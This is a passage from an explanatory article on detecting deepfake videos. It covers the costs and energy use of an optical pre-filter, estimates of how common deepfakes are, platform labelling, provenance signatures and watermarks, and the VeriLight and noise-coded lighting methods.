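Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second checks, r is the share of videos flagged, and h is the harm done by a fake that the filter misses, in the same units. Without a filter, every video gets the second check and the cost is c₂. (This treats the second check as perfect, to keep the formula short.) The filter pays when

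c₁ + f(1 − Se)h < (1 − r)c₂.

The next table uses invented costs of a tenth of a cent for the first check and $1,000 in harm for each missed fake. It assumes that one upload in 100 is fake.

| Cost of the second check | Second check on all million videos | Filter first, Celeb-DF rates | Filter first, Veo 3 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $10,000 | $15,500 | $241,000 |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | $67,400 | $329,000 |

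The filter saves a great deal if the second check costs a dollar, which might buy a couple of minutes of somebody's time. If the second check costs a cent, the platform would do better to run it on every video, because 14 missed fakes cost more than the filter saves. The filter is most useful when the second check is expensive, but false alarms also cost the most then.

Saving electricity alone is a weak reason to add the filter. According to the preprint, the best current detectors use hundreds of billions of operations per inference. At 300 billion operations per video and the team's figure of 5.5 picojoules per operation, checking all 20 million daily uploads would take about 9 kilowatt-hours. The optical filter would cut that to about 1.5 kilowatt-hours, and the team's all-digital version to about 1.7. Real systems would use more, but even a hundredfold increase would leave the total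 below one megawatt-hour a day. The saving would start to matter if the second stage had to examine thousands of frames per video.

By the same arithmetic, shrinking the encoder too far can increase total energy use. The team's 85 mJ encoder saves 93 mJ per video, but its lower specificity sends roughly another 10.7% of all uploads to the second stage. If that stage uses more than about 870 mJ per video, the smaller encoder increases the total. The 300-billion-operation detector would exceed that threshold, at 1,650 mJ.

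### How common are deepfakes?

The 1% and 0.1% are assumptions. The published figures that come closest count something else, usually what people watch and not what they upload.

In *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback puts misinformation at about 12% of the YouTube posts in its samples, weighted by how many people saw them. Its *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that AI-generated material made up 19% of the misinformation on YouTube. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2%, the same order of magnitude as the 1% in the example. But this figure covers popular posts in particular samples, and AI-generated misinformation may not be a deepfake of a person.

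Broader definitions give far higher numbers. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, found in *The TikTok AI Slop Report* that 59% of the videos TikTok showed a new account were "AI slop", about three times YouTube's rate. Slop is cheap, mass-produced AI material, much of which isn't meant to deceive anyone. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, the forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. A count suited to the filter would start from a random sample of uploads. Ye, Mehta and colleagues do this for AI-generated videos in general in *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok*.

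If 20% of uploads were realistic AI video, about three flags in four would be correct at the Veo 3 rates. The filter would send 26% of all uploads to the second stage. The platform would still have to separate frauds from advertisements, jokes and music videos, because the detector's score doesn't indicate intent.

### What a working system would need

A platform would need a different detector for videos without faces. UC Riverside's *Universal detection of fake videos* (2025) describes one, UNITE, which the university developed with Google. It analyses whole frames, including backgrounds and movement patterns. If a large share of uploads had no faces and went to such a program, the filter would save much less work than the 5% figure suggests.

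The filter would also miss faked sound if the frames were real, as when a forger puts a cloned voice over genuine footage of someone facing away from the camera.

Long videos cause a harder problem. If ten seconds of a ten-minute video are fake, all 12 randomly chosen frames miss the fake passage 82% of the time. The platform could check each ten-second stretch separately, but then a real video would have 60 chances to cause a false alarm. At the Celeb-DF specificity, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one flag is

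1 − 0.9572⁶⁰ ≈ 93%.

Errors within one video tend to repeat, so the true figure would be lower. If errors were independent, though, keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole video at 4.28% would require the detector to wrongly flag no more than about one stretch in 1,400, compared with about one in 23 now.

The filter would need regular retraining as new video generators appear. Adapting it to Veo 3 took only 50 clips, but somebody has to find and label the first 50 clips from each new generator, then check that the updated encoder still catches older fakes. Until then, nobody knows what share of the new generator's fakes the filter misses.

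The optical hardware is fast enough to check one sample per video. Twenty million uploads a day is about 230 a second, well below the 900 a second that the bench's display allows. If every upload ran for ten minutes and needed 60 checks, the platform would need at least 16 such displays, with graphics cards to supply them. The UCLA system is still lenses and mounts on a laboratory bench, so a data centre would also need sealed units that technicians can swap, and software that recalibrates them after parts shift.

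Neither the preprint nor the magazine's report on the journal version mentions a product, a licence or a trial with a platform.

### What platforms use in 2026

Platforms already run software detectors. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content and may add a label itself if its systems detect undisclosed AI content. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that this automatic detection began rolling out gradually in May 2026, using unspecified "internal signals". YouTube also offers newsrooms likeness detection to protect journalists. An optical filter would therefore have to improve on existing software.

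YouTube's system also uses provenance records and watermarks, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube expands automatic AI labeling system*. Many provenance records follow C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin and edits. A camera or program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and changing even one pixel produces a different fingerprint.

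*This prototype camera is fighting the good fight against AI photography* (Hively, 2026) describes a camera that embeds such cryptographic proof in each photo. A valid signature can show which device made a file and that nobody has altered it since, which no trained detector can do. But it doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, because the camera would also sign a photo of a screen showing a deepfake.

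Watermarks such as SynthID work from the other side, by marking what a generator made.

Both methods depend on everyone along the way adding, keeping and reading the information. The news site Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them. A second audit, in March 2026, found some progress. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, apparently because Meta records their origin in a different metadata field.

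The auditors who uploaded those posts had no reason to hide anything, but a forger can use a generator without watermarks and remove the metadata. Science Feedback found a visible label on only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation. The best argument for having a trained detector, optical or digital, is that it doesn't depend on cooperation from whoever made the video.

Labelling rules may improve cooperation. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* lists California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that have approved such rules or are about to apply them.

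### Signatures in the light at the scene

Two research groups put the evidence into the scene, so that any camera there records it. VeriLight, Columbia's system for protecting speeches, also uses a spatial light modulator, but points it at the podium or a wall beside the speaker. *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* describes a small unit that films the speaker and reduces a list of face and lip movement measurements to a 150-bit code. Each bit records which side of a random dividing plane the list falls on, so similar faces and movements give similar codes. If two lists differ by an angle θ, a given bit differs with probability θ/π. An angle of 18° changes about 15 of the 150 bits, while unrelated measurements, at 90°, differ in about 75.

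The unit adds a second code that depends on a secret key, then projects both codes as a flicker too faint to notice. To check a clip later, a service reads the flicker and compares the features recorded in it with the face on screen. Copying a genuine flicker onto a fake doesn't help the forger, because the features won't match. In tests that included more than 1,300 pairs of real and deepfaked videos, VeriLight caught every falsified video. Its AUC was still at least 0.90 when a forger altered as little as 1.35 seconds.

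The system has to be at the event, though. The team demonstrated it at distances up to 3 metres and angles up to 60°, and the recording must include the whole projected area. The prototype checks only the speaker's identity and facial movement, so someone could change the background without affecting the result. *Light-based signature platform for deepfake prevention*, a technology-transfer listing from Columbia Technology Ventures, presents the system to potential users.

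At Cornell, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, make the lamps themselves flicker in a secret, random-looking pattern. The brightness of one point in the video is then

y(t) = [l + c(t)]r + n(t),

where l is the lamp's average power, c(t) is the secret flicker, r is how strongly the point reflects that lamp's light to the camera, and n(t) is noise. Someone who knows the code can estimate r:

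r ≈ Σ c(t)y(t) / Σ c(t)².

The code averages to zero, so the steady light and most of the noise cancel. If the flicker is half as strong as the noise, 900 frames, or 30 seconds of video, give r with a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating this for every point produces a picture of the scene as that lamp alone would light it. An object that a forger adds later doesn't follow the code, so it appears dark in that picture.

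The code also marks when footage was filmed, which makes deceptive cuts visible. In one test, the Cornell team filmed an interview and spliced in an answer from an earlier sound check, so that the guest seemed to support fake political videos. The code showed that the answer was recorded before the question. Every frame in such a clip is genuine, so the UCLA detector would have no fake frames to detect.

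The VeriLight team point out that a forger might copy valid Cornell flicker onto a fake, and that a trained analyst has to interpret the pictures. Venues also have to install the lamps in advance. A wearable version might suit people who speak in many places. *$120 wearable LED pin acts as a 'watermark for humans'* (Tyson, 2026) describes a pin that flashes a new time-synchronised code every second.

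| Method | What it can establish | Where it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, optical or digital | A video resembles known fakes, whoever made it | Origin of the file; deceptive cuts of real footage |
| Signed provenance record | Which device or program made the file, and that it is unchanged since signing | Files without a record; staged scenes |
| Generator watermark | A participating generator made the clip | Clips from all other generators |
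| VeriLight | The speaker's face and lips match those at the event | Events without the unit; changed backgrounds |
| Coded lighting | What a forger inserted, cut, reordered or slowed down | Scenes without coded lamps |

A platform would probably check records and watermarks first, because reading them takes little computation. Fakes would then be rarer among the videos left for the trained detector, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong. If those checks caught 6,000 of the 10,000 fakes in the million uploads, only 0.4% of the remaining videos would be fake, and the share of correct flags at the Celeb-DF rates would fall from one in five to about one in 12.
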